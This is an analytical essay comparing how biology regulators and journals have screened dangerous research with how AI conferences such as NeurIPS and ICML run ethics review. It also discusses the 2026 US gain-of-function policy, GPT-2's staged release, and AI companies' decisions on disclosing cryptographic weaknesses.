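US regulators have refused far more experiments than journals have refused papers. Under the rules for select agents, laboratories must get permission for "restricted experiments", such as giving an agent resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it. *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015) gives figures from the division of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that handles these requests. *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a later study by Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues on the division's staff, extends the figures to 2021.

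| Period | Requests | Met the legal definition | Approved | Denied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2013 | 618 | 91 | 31 | 60 |
| 2014–2021 | 113 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

In the earlier period, the regulators denied about two-thirds of the requests that met the definition. All 68 denials across both periods involved drug resistance. Smith and colleagues think requests may have fallen because laboratories learned which experiments need permission, and they suggest that laboratories are doing fewer restricted experiments overall.

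These rates are not comparable with a journal's block rate. Laboratories send the CDC only work that might fall into a narrow legal category, while the Nature group's 74,000 submissions covered all of biology. The regulators also apply a written definition and then mostly ask whether the laboratory can do the experiment safely. They deny requests largely because an accidental or deliberate release could make a disease harder to control. A journal editor has to judge what readers might do with the information.

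The regulators also have more power and better alternatives. They can require a laboratory to use stronger containment or destroy the resulting strains, and they can ask whether a different drug-resistance marker would serve the same scientific purpose. Two of the four violations in the earlier study led to penalties ranging from $40,000 to $1 million, whereas an editor who rejects a paper has no comparable power over the author.

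Even so, the 60 denials, seven or eight a year in that period, show that scientists do propose experiments that experts consider too risky. They also support the idea that reviewing proposals stops some hazardous work before it could reach a journal. But the requirement for review covers a very narrow category of experiments, and others could reach a journal without any comparable check. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Aftergood that the requirement was "the one small bright spot" in otherwise almost unregulated pathogen research.

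### US upstream policy in 2026

The US government has since moved much further towards stopping research before it starts. On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven largely overlap with the Fink committee's 2003 list. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the consequences of the research.

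Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, their institution must assess the risks and benefits, and a new independent body then advises the funding agency. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researchers must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

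The policy also lets the independent body audit, each year, up to 25% of the projects that researchers said did not meet the definition. The journals' published procedures include no such check. If the body chose the projects at random and published the results, it could estimate how often researchers miss or conceal dangerous work.

Journals have only a small part in this system. The policy only suggests that they consider setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. It mainly covers federally funded research, though institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work they do with other funds. It does not ban purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

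The new system is not yet in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that implementation was due in mid-November, but the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might qualify stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. Separately, NIH proposed in August to extend its biosafety guidelines to all biohazards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

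ASM objected that the July policy's categories are so broad that stopping the research they cover would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If the policy stops more hazardous work, journals will receive fewer dangerous papers, and their block rates will be an even worse measure of how well they screen.

### The data that would settle it

Rappert complained in 2014 that the published figures were too fragmentary for anyone to learn from. Journals could fix part of this with little effort by publishing each year how many manuscripts they received, how many they flagged and why, and what happened to each group. They would need to record this in a standard form. Sharma and colleagues describe a scheme that journals piloted between 2017 and 2019, in which authors disclosed any DURC oversight in a free-text box, but the answers did not show how anybody had assessed the risk.

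Flag counts would still miss dangerous papers that nobody flagged. To find them, independent experts in both biology and security could re-review accepted papers without knowing whether the journal had raised concerns. Two panels could work separately to show how far experts agree on what is dangerous. A purely random sample would be impractical because, if 1 in 10,000 papers is dangerous, the panels would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could instead read most of the papers that a keyword search or language model picks out, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

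If the panels found almost no dangerous papers that the journals had missed, that would be good evidence that such papers are rare, but if they agreed on a substantial number, it would show that the journals' screening is failing. Journals would also have to track the papers they reject or redact. If most of these soon appeared elsewhere with the sensitive details intact, better screening by individual journals would do little good, and the effort would be better spent reviewing research before it begins.

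## Whether journals and conferences could govern the publication of AI research

Someone who knows biology's record might expect little from similar review in AI. The sceptical argument would go like this:

1. Leading life-science journals have expert advisers, official lists of dangerous agents and about 20 years of practice, yet they block almost nothing.
2. AI journals and conferences have less of each.
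3. Venues that are worse equipped will not control publication any better.
4. So venue-level review will not govern the publication of AI research.

No author appears to have made this argument explicitly about AI. Harris and Rappert documented how rarely journals refuse papers over dual-use risk, but they were writing about the life sciences. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) supports the second premise by stating that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks or attach conditions to publication. But it also proposes that conferences ask authors to disclose foreseeable military uses, which would make little sense if review by venues had no chance of working.

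In a 2025 article in *Applied Biosafety*, Hurst and Bobier compared the editorial policies of top life-science and AI journals. Roughly half of the life-science journals had a policy on dual-use research, compared with 22% of the AI journals. The study did not compare the journals' decisions about papers. Its results may also be a poor guide to machine learning, where researchers present much of their most important work at conferences.

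The inference from biology to AI is the weakest part of the argument, because the fact that journals rarely block papers does not show that review failed even in biology.

### What supporters expect from review

Supporters of this kind of review can accept that papers will rarely be refused, because they mainly want it to set norms, make authors think about harm earlier, and add safeguards along the way. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Jack Poulson, who founded the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

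The best evidence for a wider effect comes from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), which reports that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford launched internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, a conference helped create ethics review earlier in the research process. But Luccioni and her co-authors ran the NeurIPS process, so they were not neutral judges of its influence.

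The effect on individual authors looks weaker. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), which combined an analysis of reviews with interviews, found that authors often revise their papers but rarely cite ethics flags as a reason to redirect their research. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these papers, 57% recognised the work's dual-use potential, but only 15% reported countermeasures, and half released their source code or prompts.

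Stricter requirements might not help much. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the computer security community for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, and several warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance. Some authors might have a language model write the ethics section.

### Leaving the decision to developers or governments

A developer usually learns what its model can do before any referee does, and it can restrict access to the model as well as decide what to publish. Governments have classified intelligence and legal powers that editors lack. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends layered safeguards, including tests before deployment, access tied to verified users, and controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedures. Publishers would share responsibility with scientists, funders, companies and governments, so a single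 failure would not remove every safeguard.

In an early decision of this kind, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) OpenAI released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

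*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how other researchers responded when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generates fake news, because they thought defenders needed to study the threat. At first they gave the larger weights only to researchers who emailed them, but later they released those too. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019.

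The delay lasted about nine months, and other people could partly undo it, but it gave researchers time to argue about the risks before the full model was released. No journal or conference made the decision, and a company that decides alone has commercial reasons both to publish and to keep secrets.

### What AI conferences have done

The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, as *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* noted at the time. The organisers recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised concerns from a referee. The conference rejected four, a number that VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also gives.

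Later figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), Luccioni and colleagues, and a NeurIPS post (2023).

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Sent to ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 |
| 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | not given |
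| 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | not given |

The two totals for 2022 come from different posts, and neither post explains why they differ. That year the ethics chairs recommended either rejecting four dataset papers or accepting them only with conditions, but left the decision to others. In 2021 the separate datasets track also rejected one paper, partly over ethical concerns.

In 2020, NeurIPS rejected about one submission in 2,400 on ethical grounds. That is slightly more than the share of biology papers that the Nature group flagged for biosecurity, let alone rejected, in 2005–2008. An AI conference with no screening experience refused papers more often than journals that had screened for years, so the sceptics cannot assume that less practice means fewer refusals.

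However, ethics review covers much more than misuse. Referees at NeurIPS also flag papers for biased data, missing consent, copyright problems and poor documentation. The category closest to misuse is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which also covers human rights concerns. They chose it for 52 papers in 2021 and 76 main-track papers in 2023, about 0.6% of submissions each year. Nobody has published how many of those papers could have helped someone do serious harm.

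The other large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has no category named misuse or dual use. ICML's *Research Ethics* gives weapons as an example of an application authors should discuss, but does not require them to comprehensively address risks from general-purpose methods that people might apply in unforeseeable or speculative ways. Many worries about advanced AI concern such methods. The ethics flag is optional on the 2026 review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces.

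In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that ethics review is not punitive and that only gross violations of its code may lead to rejection, in rare cases. The conference invited authors whose papers it had rejected this way to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS appears to have published no counts of its ethics reviews for 2024, 2025 or 2026, and ICML appears to have published none for any year. The ethics chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) said in its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) that they had trouble predicting their workload, and asked for statistics from several conference cycles.

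Conferences can reject many papers at once when a rule is clear. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on using language models. Hantke and colleagues report that the USENIX Security conference in 2025 rejected over 20% of papers in its first cycle, mainly for lacking a newly required ethics section. Organisers could check compliance with both rules without judging how dangerous the research was.

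### Does the venue see the work before the public does?

AI research is often public before a conference has decided whether to accept it. Researchers commonly post papers on the preprint server arXiv first, and companies announce results on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Luccioni and colleagues mention a worry that publicity during review could sway NeurIPS referees, which would not arise if submissions stayed private. Once a developer has released a model's weights, a conference cannot recall the copies.

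A supporter could reply that researchers still want the prestige of acceptance. A conference could therefore make rules about what authors release before submitting, and reject papers that break them. This might work for academics and students, whose careers depend on publications. It would have less influence on a company that can reach the whole field with a blog post.

Governing the publication of AI research would also require conferences to act together, or authors would take their papers to the most permissive one. Hantke and colleagues found that the four leading security conferences still have inconsistent ethics rules. They also describe a recurring complaint that ethical evaluation comes only after researchers have done the work. Proposed remedies include having researchers register their plans in advance and creating a network of review boards that could examine projects early.

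Researchers sometimes argue that holding back a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual decision, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That is a good response to an author who uses the argument as an excuse, but if a conference acted alone, another group could still publish the same thing elsewhere.

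### Can a reviewer recognise danger from the paper?

In a 2021 test, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee's referees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not random, but each committee missed most of the papers the other flagged.

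The ethics reviewers disagreed as well. Of the papers that two of them read, both found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they disagreed over another 26%, as calculated from percentages that Bengio and colleagues give. Late in the process, the organisers ran keyword searches and found that referees had failed to flag some papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

These results concern ethics in general, and reviewers might agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether a paper would help someone attack a power grid. They might also agree less often, because few machine learning referees know much about attackers. The NeurIPS chairs admit in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that the conference's existing reviewers may not be qualified for some newer topics. The main track received 21,575 submissions that year.

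Getting the right papers to specialist ethics reviewers is probably harder than finding enough reviewers. If referees had flagged main-track papers at the 2023 rate, ethics reviewers would have had about 690 to read in 2025. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, the conference would have needed about 280 people, fewer than the 396 who served in 2023. To help identify the right papers, Bengio and colleagues recommended clearer guidance for referees and a systematic automated search early in the process.

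Some dangers are also hard to see in any single paper. A training method may look harmless until someone applies it to a much larger model, which the paper may not describe. Other problems are easy to see. The 2021 reviewers found papers that described attacks on publicly deployed systems although the authors had not adequately warned the organisations responsible. A referee doesn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to ask whether the authors gave adequate warning.

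### Are there options between printing and refusing?

AI research has more parts that can be withheld than the H5N1 papers did. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can separately release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Each helps different people. Code mostly helps attackers who could not write it themselves, while trained models help those who cannot afford to train their own. A conference could accept a paper and ask the authors to withhold the part most useful for harm.

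In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes to address ethical concerns, and all eight eventually appeared. Ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restrictions on distributing data or code. The conference rejected one main-track paper over ethical concerns that year, because its authors could not realistically make the required changes in time.

Managed access is also becoming more practical. In 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers on AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders, and the sensitive data were reportedly placed under managed access. The journal had wanted such a system for the H5N1 details in 2012, but none existed. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biosecurity risk assessment, similarly restricts access to its full set of 107 evaluations, though anyone can download two paired examples.

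As with the H5N1 papers, withholding details achieves little if outsiders can easily work them out. The Brown students recreated GPT-2, but fewer people could recreate a model that is very expensive to train.

### Does the comparison with biology hold?

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that one field's disclosure norms suit another. They were mainly concerned with computer security, from which AI researchers had borrowed the idea that openness usually helps defenders. But the warning also applies to biology, including to predictions about AI's future based on how often biology journals block papers.

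In their account, publication helps attackers most when they could use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders when they did not already know about the problem, an effective fix exists, and they can spread it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Some biological viruses do not, because nobody can make a vaccine against them.

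Many misuses of AI exploit habits that are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices, and screening calls for fake ones might require widespread surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more to enable misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases. They do not consider the other benefits of publication, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

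Their analysis dates from 2020, but it fits two decisions Anthropic made in 2026. In July the company published new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the findings did not affect any systems in use. Publication therefore gave attackers little they could use immediately, and other cryptographers could learn from it.

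In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic withheld its methods. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses, but organisations need time to adopt them. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Until others have moved too, a warning that leaves out the methods gives defenders most of what they need while helping attackers much less.

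No journal or conference took part in that decision, and it is hard to see what one could have added in time. Independent editors might have questioned the companies' judgement, since both sell AI models and the government they consulted could use a weakness in encryption for its own purposes. The statement also points out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If another group finds and publishes the same weaknesses, the companies' restraint will only have delayed their disclosure.
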